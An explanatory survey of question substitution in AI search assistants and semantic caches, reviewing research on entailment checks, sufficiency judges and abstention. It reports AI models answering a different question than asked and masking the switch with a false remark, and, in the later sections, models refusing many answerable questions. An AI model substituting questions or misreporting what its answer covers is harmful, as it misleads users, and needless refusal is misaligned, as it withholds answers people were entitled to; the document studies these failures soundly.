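Someone has to notice an error before anyone can report it, and that often takes outside knowledge. People who don't know the right answer are the most likely to search for it, and because they don't know it, they are also the least likely to spot a mistake. Punwasi, the user who asked about Hulk Hogan, had already read about a possible lawsuit over Hogan's death. The German doctor learned of the false reply from a colleague, and it is unknown how many other people had read and believed it by then.

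Courts hear about an even narrower group of errors. The doctor and the publisher had reputations to defend and could ask a judge for an order, but a student who makes a wasted trip to the library has little reason to sue. Court cases will therefore include many mix-ups between people or companies and very few cases where the assistant ignored a date or an exception, however common each error is. The bank engineers who found that a cache had ignored "after hours" had access to the logs, which a customer would not.

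Journalists also choose which errors to describe. Oumi's accuracy figures imply roughly 650 wrong answers in October and 390 in February, but the two articles describe only three in any detail. Two involve famous musicians, and all three are easy to explain in a sentence or two. The articles don't show whether these three are typical, so the one possible substitution among them can't be used to estimate how many of the wrong answers were substitutions.

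Reports are also difficult to check later. The judgment in the Berlin case, LG Berlin II (2026), notes that Google generates its overviews and AI Mode replies anew for every search, so no one can be sure of reproducing them. A report may therefore be true even if a journalist repeats the search and gets a correct answer. In Munich, the publisher relied on saved copies attached to emails and on a printout of the results page. Pfitzer advises people in the same position to take screenshots that include the search terms, date and time.

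News coverage can make a rare but funny mistake look common, while a frequent mistake that nobody notices gets no coverage, so the number of published incidents can't be used to estimate how often substitution happens. The best-documented incidents are still valuable because they show that substitution happens outside experiments, where researchers usually write or select the misleading passage. In Aachen and Munich, nobody had planted the articles that a major public assistant applied to the wrong doctor and the wrong company.

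## Tests of question-entailment checks

Before an assistant uses a page or stored answer that it found by similarity, it could check whether the text also answers the user's question. Researchers were studying this relation, called question entailment, long before today's assistants. Some of their checks compare two questions, and others start with the answer and work back to the question.

### A relation with a direction

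*A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman, 2019) defines question A as entailing question B when every answer to B is also a correct answer to A. In practice, A is the user's new question and B is one that already has an answer.

One question can entail another without the reverse being true. Suppose a visiting student asks whether visiting students can borrow books in August, and the library has a page that answers "Which groups can borrow books in August?" Any complete answer to the page's question also answers the student's, but someone who wants to know which groups can borrow learns little from an answer about visiting students. Cosine similarity cannot express this difference because it gives the same number whichever question comes first.

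In the original library example, the page is about students in general. "Nobody can borrow books in August" would settle the visiting student's case, but "Yes, students can" would not, because the library may make an exception for visitors. The second answer is enough to rule out entailment, since the definition requires every possible answer about students in general to settle the visiting student's case too.

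This test is stricter than an assistant needs, since the assistant has a specific answer to judge. If the page's answer is that nobody can borrow in August, the assistant can safely pass it on, even though the two questions fail the test. A check that uses the stored answer can therefore accept some matches that a check of the questions alone should reject.

### Whether a partial answer counts

Later in the same paper, Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman give a looser definition, in which an answer to B may be a complete or partial answer to A. This helps when people ask several things at once. One user asked how to start helping a mother with Alzheimer's and the father caring for her, and what financial options were available to people on fixed incomes. An answer to "What resources are available for Alzheimer's caregivers?" would be useful, though it covers only part of the question.

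The looser definition also allows a system to drop conditions stated in the question. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman want a request for cold medications for a 30-year-old woman to match a general question about cold medications, because the general answers are still relevant to her. Ignoring her age is probably harmless, but ignoring a pregnancy she had mentioned could be dangerous, and the definition does not distinguish the two cases.

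The survey *Biomedical Question Answering* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) gives only the strict form, which comes from earlier work by Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman. The strict form is better for preventing question substitution. A partial answer can still be a good reply, but only if the assistant tells the user which part of the question it covers.

### The 2019 study

Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman tested two ways of recognising entailment between questions. One was a neural network that turned each question into a list of numbers and classified the pair. The other was logistic regression, a simple statistical method that weighs a few measurements of the pair, including five measures of shared wording, the number of shared nouns and verbs, the ratio of the questions' lengths, and whether both questions were of the same type, such as questions about treatment.

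Only one of these measurements, the ratio of lengths, depends on which question the user asked, so the classifier had very little information for learning a directed relation.

They used five datasets. Two contain pairs of sentences: SNLI, which people wrote from image captions, and MultiNLI, which covers several kinds of written and spoken English. The other three contain pairs of questions, from the website Quora, from family doctors (Clinical-QE) and from a forum in Qatar (SemEval-cQA). The main test was a new set of 850 pairs, each with a question that a member of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine and a frequently asked question from a government health website. The table shows accuracy for four of the training sets:

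| Training data | Pairs | Neural network, tested on similar data | Neural network, tested on health questions | Logistic regression, tested on health questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 569,037 | 82.8% | 49.4% | 67.1% |
| MultiNLI | about 393,000 | 78.5% | 54.8% | 64.9% |
| Quora | 404,279 | 83.6% | 52.8% | 52.1% |
| Clinical-QE | 8,588 | 93.1% | 57.2% | 73.2% |

Of the 850 pairs, 445 were not entailed, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 52.4%. The network that did well on Quora's questions scored barely higher than that baseline on the health questions. The model trained on the forum questions also did much worse on the health questions. The small set of doctors' questions was the most useful for training, probably because its subject was closest to that of the test.

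Even the 73.2% is weak evidence about dropped conditions. The researchers built the negative pairs from questions that differed in topic or type, and checked them by hand. They built the positive pairs from questions that shared both. One positive pair matches a request for information on two heart conditions with a question about only one. A classifier could do well on this test without learning when an omitted detail matters.

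The researchers built MedQuAD, a collection of 47,457 question-answer pairs from 12 websites of the US National Institutes of Health, to supply the system's answers. They generated most of the questions from page structure and section titles, with patterns such as "What is the outlook for DISEASE?" When a user asked something, a search engine retrieved up to 100 stored questions, and the logistic regression model removed those it classified as not entailed. The system ranked the rest by a score that weighted the search engine and the entailment model equally.

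One question-entailment system was tested on 104 health questions from LiveQA, a 2017 competition. Assessors graded each answer on a four-step scale, which was converted to 0 to 3 points. The system's search engine alone averaged 0.711, and the full system averaged 0.827. The best entry in the original competition had scored 0.637, so the paper on the system reports an improvement of 29.8%. However, the search engine alone accounted for more than a third of that gain, probably largely because of the carefully chosen collection it searched.

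The reported scores correspond to these counts for the first answer to each question:

| Grade of the first answer | Search alone | Search and entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 8 | 12 |
| Correct but incomplete | 12 | 14 |
| Incorrect but related | 26 | 22 |
| Incorrect, or no answer | 58 | 56 |

Most substituted answers would probably be in the third row, "incorrect but related". Entailment reduced the number of questions in that row by only four, and three quarters of the first answers were still wrong or missing. The assessors also noticed that many answers were of the right type but had the wrong focus, for example by giving the treatment for a different disease.

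### Entailment as a way of ranking answers

Weinzierl and Harabagiu (2021), in *The University of Texas at Dallas HLTRI's Participation in EPIC-QA*, used entailment for a competition on COVID-19 questions. Their system started from the candidate answers:

1. A search found sentences that might answer the user's question.
2. A language model generated questions that each sentence could answer.
3. A classifier identified the generated questions that the user's question entailed.
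4. The system moved up the sentences that seemed to answer the most new parts of the user's question.

For the question "What is the origin of COVID-19", a sentence about the outbreak in Wuhan produced the question "Where did COVID-19 originate?" The two questions match only partially, since the user might also want to know which animal the virus came from. Partial matches were useful because the competition rewarded answers that added new facts.

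The entailment step improved the results slightly. It raised the strictest of the competition's three scores from 0.413 to 0.421 for experts' questions, which equalled the best entry, and from 0.353 to 0.363 for the public's questions. These scores measure the number of new facts and the length of the answers, so they don't show whether entailment prevented any substitution.

The classifier was also trained on Quora's labels, which mark whether two questions are duplicates. Duplication is symmetric, whereas entailment can hold when one question is broader than the other. The classifier's 89.6% accuracy on held-out Quora pairs is therefore weaker evidence that it recognises entailment than that it recognises duplicates.

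### Language models as judges

Language models can now judge a pair of questions from written instructions, without special training. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to examine 13,669 matches from a simulated semantic cache. They asked the model whether a correct and complete answer to the stored question would also be correct and complete for the new one. This is the strict form of question entailment, though they don't call it that, and they point out that swapping the two questions can change the result.

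They judged samples from three collections: chatbot conversations (LMSYS), questions from Quora, and a set of instructions that often follow a template (MOSS). The ranges in the table cover six rules for deciding which entries a full cache should delete:

| Collection | Queries that found a match | Matches judged reusable | Reusable among the closest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 51–57% | 3.1–3.9% | 8.9% |
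| Quora | 51–60% | 2.1–3.1% | 16.2% |
| MOSS | 98% | 24.7–27.0% | 74.5% |

Much of this poor result comes from the setup. The cache accepted any match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.55, a very loose threshold, and the team had removed exact duplicates, which would have been the easiest matches to get right. But even the closest matches in LMSYS were mostly unusable. Many of those prompts shared a long standard opening and differed only in the text after it, so their embeddings were almost the same.

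The judge may have made many errors, and the team had no human labels to check it against. Wrongly accepting only 3% of bad matches would produce figures like those for LMSYS and Quora even if none of the stored answers were reusable. The judge may also have been too strict, as the one in the InstCache study sometimes seemed to be. A second service running the same model gave the same verdict on 98.6% of 1,931 pairs, but two copies of a model can make the same mistakes.

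*Krites*, the cache described earlier that checks borderline matches in the background, gives its judge the stored answer as well as both questions. The judge must compare intent, names, places, times and quantities, and consider whether the answer is out of date or too personal to reuse. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human labels on 99 of 100 borderline pairs.

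That is the most encouraging result for a judge of question pairs, but with only 100 pairs, one disagreement is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 5%. Overall agreement also combines two errors with very different consequences: accepting a near-miss and rejecting a good match.

Xin and Abouelseoud measured wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately for a much smaller model. It scored how relevant a stored answer was to the user's new question, without comparing that question with the one the answer was written for. In one of their examples, a user who wants to pause a subscription could get instructions for cancelling it. On search queries, 21% to 50% of the borderline matches that the model approved were wrong, depending on the settings, and 33% to 74% of those it rejected were right. Ranking the matches by similarity worked better.

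Relevance is a poor substitute for entailment in such cases. "Yes, students can borrow books in August" is highly relevant to the visiting student's question, and instructions for cancelling are highly relevant to someone who wants to pause, but neither answers the question asked.

Training the model on labelled matches from the same collection raised the probability that it would score a randomly chosen good match above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing would give 0.5. The probability rose from 0.72 to 0.88 on prompts from a chatbot comparison site, from 0.60 to 0.71 on search queries, and from 0.63 to 0.74 on Quora's questions. With thresholds chosen on earlier queries and tested on later ones, the trained model beat similarity alone at all 18 settings. At the same error rate, it let the cache answer up to 6.9 percentage points more queries on the chatbot prompts, but at most 2.3 points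 more on the search queries and 0.9 on Quora.

Training still helped when the team deliberately made up to about 30% of the labels wrong, though the gain was small at that level. Training made results worse on several years of real customer-support messages, because the share of good matches changed over time. An operator would therefore need to keep collecting labels after the check goes live.

*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* reports that in the small test of the company-data cache described earlier, each check caught errors that all the others missed. The initial similarity filter rejected all seven paraphrases that the cache failed to answer. The later checks accepted every good match that reached them.

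### Turning the answer into a statement

A system can also test whether its source supports the answer to the question as the user put it. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, did this in four steps:

1. A question-answering model proposes an answer from a passage.
2. A second model combines the question and the answer into a statement.
3. A third model rewrites the sentence that contains the answer so that it makes sense without the rest of the passage.
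4. A fourth model judges whether the rewritten sentence entails the statement. This task is called natural language inference, or NLI.

In one example, the question is "What naval base fell to the Normans?" and the proposed answer is Dyrrachium. Combining them gives the statement "The naval base Dyrrachium fell to the Normans", but the source sentence describes the base falling to the Byzantines, so the check rejects the answer. This is a plausible way to catch question substitution because the statement includes the user's conditions even if they didn't affect the model's answer.

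Chen and colleagues tested the check on SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions closely resemble answerable ones. It rejected 78.5% of a model's answers to unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable ones. The NLI model had not been trained on SQuAD 2.0, so it could not have learned its question writers' habits.

In a test across five datasets, a system answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about. Its average score for word overlap with the correct answers was 81.6 when it used only the answering model's confidence and 87.1 when it also used an NLI model. This improvement required further training of the NLI model on question-answer data. Models trained only on ordinary NLI data did poorly when used alone.

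Some of the apparent errors were reasonable rejections. When asked who plays the bad guy in the television series *The Good Place*, the answering model correctly gave Ted Danson, but the source didn't identify his character as the bad guy, so the check rejected the answer. Chen and colleagues examined 100 errors from each of three datasets and found 23 such cases in Natural Questions and 42 in TriviaQA. These rejections lower a check's ordinary accuracy score, although rejecting unsupported answers could protect users when those answers are wrong.

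Converting a question and its answer into a statement can change the question. For "How old is the vice president of the United States?", the answering model gave "Mike Pence", and the converter wrote "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". That was true at the time, and a source could easily support it, but the statement doesn't give his age. Conversion and rewriting errors together made up less than 10% of the errors examined.

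The library example is harder for this method than the naval base example. The statement is "Visiting students can borrow books in August", and the source is "Students can borrow books in August". If the NLI model treats the source as a rule for all students, the statement follows from it and passes the check. The page doesn't mention the exception. A stricter model might reject the statement because the page doesn't mention visitors, but it would also reject many correct answers that rest on general rules.

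### Regenerating the question

Another check asks which question the answer seems to answer. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, made this the basis of a score called answer relevance, which is part of a widely available tool for testing search assistants. Like the relevance score in the QuIM-RAG test, it is the average cosine similarity between the user's question and questions that a language model generates from the answer alone:

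AR = (1/n) × [cos(e(q), e(q₁)) + … + cos(e(q), e(qₙ))]

q is the user's question, and q₁ to qₙ are the generated questions. Ragas' documentation for *answer relevance* gives three as the default for n and states that the score does not measure factual accuracy. "Visiting students can borrow" and "Visiting students cannot borrow" could produce the same question and get the same score.

A regenerated question could show the difference, but comparing embeddings hides it. With the word-counting embedding, the general "Yes" would still score 0.87 against the visiting student's question.

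A correct answer in different words, such as "No, guest undergraduates don't get loans in August", could score only 0.25. A trained embedding model would raise this score, but it would not reliably lower the score of an answer to a similar question.

The check also depends on how the assistant words its reply. A bare "Yes" gives the model almost nothing to reconstruct a question from. If the assistant instead replies "Yes, visiting students can borrow books in August", the model will probably regenerate the user's exact question, and the reply will get nearly full marks even if its only source is the general page. Testing a statement against the source is more likely to catch this reply, because it checks for evidence about visiting students.

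Es and colleagues tested the RAGAS answer relevance score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, people chose the more relevant of two answers. The score matched their choice 78% of the time, while ChatGPT's grades from 0 to 10 matched it only 52% of the time. But the team had produced one answer in each pair by telling ChatGPT to answer incompletely, so the test shows little about how the score handles complete answers to a different question.

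*ARES* (2023) replaced Ragas's formula with language models trained to judge relevance, and its relevance judgments were on average 14.4 percentage points more accurate than Ragas's. This suggests that comparing embeddings limits the accuracy of Ragas's score, although the judges also benefited from training. A check could still regenerate the question from the answer, but compare it with the original using an entailment judge instead of cosine similarity, much as Weinzierl and Harabagiu did when ranking answers.

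### How many errors a check leaves

The value of any of these checks depends on how many near-misses reach it. Take 1,000 matches and suppose that 50 are near-misses and 950 are good. Suppose also that a check catches 90% of the near-misses and wrongly rejects 5% of the good matches. All of these rates are invented. The check then

- catches 45 near-misses and lets 5 through;
- accepts about 902 good matches and rejects about 48.

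With the check, the system uses about 908 matches, 5 of them wrong, so its error rate falls from 5% to about 0.6%. The check also rejects 48 good matches, slightly more than the number of near-misses it catches. More than half of its rejections are therefore mistakes, even though it rejects only one good match in 20. Xin and Abouelseoud's figure for rejected matches that were right can therefore look alarming even when a check is useful.

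In general, the share of accepted matches that are wrong is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

where p is the share of matches that are near-misses, c is the share of near-misses that the check catches, and r is the share of good matches that it rejects. Some of the rates in this table come from studies, but no study measured any of these combinations:

| Bad matches before the check | Check | Bad matches accepted, per 1,000 | Good matches lost, per 1,000 | Error rate after the check |
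|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (invented) | Catches 90%, rejects 5% of good matches (invented) | 5 | 48 | 0.6% |
| 10% (*TweakLLM*) | The same | 10 | 45 | 1.2% |
| 97% (roughly Kulkarni and colleagues) | The same | 97 | 2 | 77% |
| 5% (invented) | Catches 78.5%, rejects 17.5% of good matches (Chen and colleagues) | 11 | 166 | 1.4% |

*TweakLLM* (2025) estimated that, at a similarity threshold of 0.70, about 10% of matches between Quora questions would not accurately answer the user. Kulkarni and colleagues also used Quora questions but found that about 97% of matches were unusable. The two studies used different matching models, thresholds and labels, so an operator can't take either rate as typical of Quora, let alone of another collection.

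When 97% of matches are bad, even a check that catches nine in ten of them lets through more bad matches than good ones. An operator in that position needs a better way of finding candidates before adding a check. The calculation also assumes that the check catches every kind of near miss equally well. If it catches nearly every wrong name but only half of the dropped conditions, the 90% catch rate will be far too optimistic for the visiting student's question.

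In a cache, rejecting a good match mostly adds delay. In the company-data system, an answer from the cache took 408 milliseconds and a new one took 3,420, so the 48 wrongly rejected matches would add about two and a half minutes of waiting across 1,000 queries. An assistant that runs the check on its final answer may have nothing else to offer, so it could tell those 48 users that it found no answer when it had a correct one.

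## Trials of other remedies

An entailment check runs after the system has found a page or a stored answer. Designers can also intervene before the search, between the search and the answer, or in the wording of the reply. Most trials of these remedies measure general accuracy, which can improve even if the assistant gets no better at noticing when a page answers a different question.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested several remedies on questions much closer to near-misses. They built a search collection from the wiki of the video game *Minecraft* as it stood on 31 March 2025, then used pages created later to write 300 questions that the collection cannot answer. One is about how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The wiki had no page on it until July 2025, so the search returns leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, each with its own number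 of points. Another 700 questions have answers in the collection.

Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would give 0 points, then offered the figure for golden armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text listed only the other four materials. Only Gemma's reply counts as a correct abstention, which must state that the answer is unavailable without denying that the item exists. The failure rate counts denials and invented numbers as well as substituted items, so it does not measure question substitution alone.

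### Before the search

The simplest safeguard is to search with the user's original question as well as any rewrites. Shanian, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Better Together*, using 470 questions about a simulated company with about 512,000 documents. Searching with the original question alone put a relevant document in the first ten results 39.2% of the time. Adding a second search, using the question with a passage written by a language model appended, raised this to 47.9%.

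Merging the results of four methods scored 51.7%. Taking more results from the original search scored only 44.3%, so most of the gain came from different queries finding different documents. But on a set of ambiguous questions, the same merge scored 93.1%, compared with 95.5% for the best single method. The methods mostly found the same documents on that set, and wrong documents that they agreed on displaced the right ones. Rewriting also took 9 to 18 times as long as a plain search on the two smaller collections.

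The four-way merge left out a method that deliberately searches for near-misses. For a question about the side effects of Tylenol, it might search for the side effects of ibuprofen. This can turn up useful pages, but it also gives the model accurate information about the wrong drug. The main scores could not show whether the model then answered the wrong question, because they measured only whether the search returned a relevant document. The team also left out the 30 questions that the company's documents could not answer.

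Thakur and colleagues did include such questions. When they added three rewrites to the original question, the average correct abstention rate of twelve models fell from 54.7% to 52.5%, and their average accuracy on answerable questions fell from 70.1% to 69.4%. Few of the differences for individual models were statistically significant, so the rewrites did not appear to help. They did not test searching with the rewrites alone, so their results do not show how much the original question protects against a bad rewrite.

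Each question opened with a short, irrelevant scene, such as a player riding across the plains, and deleting it raised the correct abstention rate of ten models from 50.9% to 57.4%. This gives some support for stripping filler from queries, provided that the user's conditions stay in.

A system could also rewrite a question only when a test predicts a benefit. Kotte tried this with the weak predictor described earlier, keeping the original finance question whenever the predictor predicted harm. The search score was 0.499, compared with 0.500 for never rewriting and 0.448 for always rewriting. The predictor flagged 86.5% of the harmful rewrites, but about six in ten of the rewrites it flagged were harmless. Across three collections, a rule that allowed rewriting only for the pandemic papers did slightly better than the predictor.

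Shanian and colleagues had more success with a different test. Their system first searched with the original question and ran the second search only if the reranker scored the top result below 0.65. In a simulation, it ran the second search for 39% of the company questions and got about half the benefit of always searching twice. It made the results worse in only one of 1,410 trials, probably because it added results instead of replacing the query.

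That test would not help the visiting student much. The general library page would probably get a high score, and the system would treat the search as a success.

The effect of rewriting also depends on how good the search system already is. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) reports that rewriting consistently hurt the best search model it tested and helped weaker ones. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026), letting a model decide case by case whether to rewrite gave the best rankings. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that makes a similar choice and can leave the question unchanged. These results concern only how well the search finds documents.

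Keeping the user's conditions in an explicit list is a more direct remedy. BOUND includes such a list in its brief when training search agents, but the effect of the list alone is unknown. A system can also use the list after the search to check whether the passages cover every condition.

### Judging whether the passages are enough

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined this check in *Sufficient Context*. The context is sufficient if the passages contain enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a judge can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer.

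The definition is fairly strict about missing information. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. By the same standard, a page about students in general should not be sufficient for a question about visiting students, although a judge, like an entailment check, might treat it as a rule for all students.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 cases. The team made many of the cases hard by including closely related text that did not answer the question. The result is encouraging for such near-misses, but the sample is small.

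Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. The stronger models answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context correctly, sometimes because they remembered a missing fact and sometimes because a yes-or-no question is easy to guess. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's own confidence to predict which answers would be wrong. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. For one model on one set of questions, the sufficiency verdict added nothing. With open models, estimating confidence took a lot of extra computation because it required sampling 20 answers per question. The questions came from general collections, not from near-miss tests.

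The same study found that models abstained less once they had search results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since the passages let a model answer questions that it could not answer before. When Thakur and colleagues looked only at unanswerable questions, a single search raised the average correct abstention rate from 17.1% to 56.4%, though more than two in five replies still failed to abstain correctly. Search results may help a model detect that information is missing, as when a list covers four other materials but not copper.

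Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, built a much cheaper judge, RINSE, and tested it partly on near-misses. They compared versions of the same example with sufficient and insufficient evidence. To make the evidence insufficient, they replaced a needed passage with a related one, deleted it, or kept the passages and changed the question.

A check that does well on unrelated replacement questions may be almost useless on similar ones. On passages from SQuAD 2.0, counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were ones that crowdworkers had written to resemble answerable ones.

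RINSE combines three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages together as sufficient. The total is

s = Σ [hᵣ − cᵣ(n) − μᵣ] / σᵣ

where hᵣ is one of the three raw scores and cᵣ(n) corrects it for the number of passages, n. The constants μᵣ and σᵣ, estimated from training examples, put the three scores on a common scale.

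Across six datasets, RINSE ranked the sufficient version higher 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model asked directly. Its result on its weakest dataset was 68.4%. It took 36.5 milliseconds per question. These figures do not show how often RINSE would decide correctly in a live assistant, which has only one set of passages and must use a threshold. The average also combines cases with near-miss questions and cases with missing passages.

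Instructing a model to abstain worked much less well. Chen, Hua and Xiao told twelve models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, and the models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the insufficient cases. In Setiawan's *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), however, three small models answered at most 3% of questions when the passages lacked the answer. Those models had to fill in a separate field with "answer" or "abstain", which may have helped, and the passages may have been less likely to elicit an answer.

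When Setiawan edited one passage to support a false answer, the models answered 41.6% of the time. Abstaining when the answer disagreed with the model's memory cut this to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers. The edited passage made a false claim about the question asked, so this is not evidence about models answering a similar question instead.

### Correcting or repeating the search

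Two older systems made the check part of the search process. *Self-RAG* (2023) trained a language model to produce special markers as it writes. The markers record whether to search, whether a passage is relevant, and whether the passage supports the text fully, partly or not at all. The model can easily mark a near-miss as relevant, and can just as easily mark an answer as supported if it repeats the passage and drops the condition. In the test of RINSE, Self-RAG scored 74.6%, the best of ten earlier methods.

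*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) uses a separate small model to score each document against the question, and the scores decide what happens next. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the rules for one collection of questions, on a scale from −1 to 1:

- If any document scores above 0.59, the system extracts the useful parts of the documents and answers from them.
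- If every document scores below −0.99, it discards them all and searches the web.
- Otherwise, it combines the documents with a web search.

One convincing near-miss is enough to trigger the first rule. The second applies only when every document scores close to the minimum, and a page about students in general is unlikely to score that low.

Letting a model search again can make it less likely to abstain when it should. Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of search if they judged the first passages insufficient. The average correct abstention rate fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Doubling the number of passages in a single search also lowered correct abstention, so part of the harm probably came from the extra text rather than the new queries.

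In one case, a player asked about the types of "Sulfur Cube", a creature that the collection did not cover. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search, but after further searches it found a page about another creature and wrote "The Magma Cube (sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube') comes in three size-based archetypes". This is a clear case of question substitution, and the false remark in brackets hides it from the user.

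### Training models on bad search results

*RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models on deliberately damaged search results. The models learned to label each document as helpful, related but unhelpful, irrelevant or false, and to give the correct answer despite the bad documents. The label "related but unhelpful" fits the general library page.

The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave an exactly correct answer, averaged over three general question sets. In the last column, all five documents were on the right subject but did not contain the answer.

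| Method | Ordinary search results | Related but unhelpful documents only |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary search assistant | 43.8% | 16.9% |
| Corrective RAG, without web search | 39.4% | 21.0% |
| RbFT | 48.4% | 31.1% |

When given unhelpful documents, the ordinary assistant did worse than with no search, while the assistant trained with RbFT did better than with no search. Training on either task alone was less effective, at 28.4% for labelling and 28.9% for answering. But RbFT always rewarded answering over abstaining, even when no document contained the answer. Like the distractor training by Amiraz and colleagues, it mainly helps when the model can already answer the question without the documents. The unhelpful documents came from below fiftieth place in the search results, so they were probably less likely to mislead the assistant than a page that ranks first.

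Other groups have trained models to abstain. Thakur and colleagues tested one of these, Trust-Align 3B, on the *Minecraft* questions. Its correct abstention rate was 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions that had answers.

### Wrong answers and needless refusals

Trust-Align's gain looks smaller when we count both kinds of error. It handled about 161 more of the 300 unanswerable questions correctly, but it also refused 395 of the 700 answerable ones. The original model had scored 43.2% on those 395, equivalent to about 171 correct answers. Some of the other refusals replaced wrong answers, which is an improvement. But most real assistants probably get a smaller share of unanswerable questions than this test contained, so needless refusals would matter more.

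These are results for several models after a single search:

| Model | Correct abstentions | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with reasoning | 15.6% | 99.9% | 76.3% |

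Gemma's result suggests that a model can abstain well without refusing often. However, Gemma had an advantage because the team also used it to check the questions, and kept an unanswerable one only if Gemma classified the passages as not answering it. Across the 27 general models in the study, neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention, so operators can't rely on a newer or larger model to fix the problem.

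Instructions also affect how often models refuse to answer. *RefusalBench* (2025), which measures missed and needless refusals separately, tells models to answer only from the supplied text. With that instruction, models in Thakur and colleagues' study declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Many of the refusals on answerable questions were reasonable, because each model had only one passage, often the wrong one.

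The right balance depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer costs w points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it is worth p − w(1 − p) on average. That is positive only if

p > w / (1 + w)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the assistant should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, as it might for a drug dose, the threshold is 90%.

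### Telling the user

Besides answering plainly or refusing, an assistant can state the general rule and say which condition the source doesn't cover. For example, it can reply, "Students can borrow books in August, but the page doesn't mention visiting students." The user then knows what still needs checking.

Tests that sort replies into answers and refusals handle such a reply badly. *MARO* (2026) notes that most abstention benchmarks have only these two categories, and it adds one for hedged replies. Some hedged replies decline to answer and then answer anyway, which helps the user only if the reply explains what the answer covers.

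*Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline and then state what information is missing. It reports that this model refused and explained better than the other models it tested. On the *Minecraft* questions, much of the improvement in abstention came from the prompt. The untrained model reached 75.7% with the same prompt, and training raised this to 87.7%.

An assistant can also be wrong when it states that the answer is missing. When asked which animal frightens cave spiders, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that the text did not contain the answer and that it would need information about what scares them. But according to the top passage, cave spiders are scared of armadillos.

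Having the assistant state the question it is answering works only if it has detected the switch. Qwen3 labelled its second figure as being for golden armour, although it also wrongly denied that copper armour existed. GPT-OSS treated the two creatures as one, so it might well have displayed the user's question above an answer about the Magma Cube. A separate check that infers the question from the answer would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

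A clarifying question requires an extra turn from the user and is better suited to requests that leave something out. The agents that Wen and colleagues studied seldom asked one in that situation. The visiting student, however, has already stated the condition, and an assistant that has overlooked "visiting" has no reason to ask about it.

The *DeclineCraft* scores cover only what replies contain, so they don't show what readers notice. A small line showing the interpreted question may do little to help someone who has already read a confident "Yes". Researchers could test this by showing some people the answer with the interpreted question beside it and others the answer alone, then comparing how many in each group spot the missing word.
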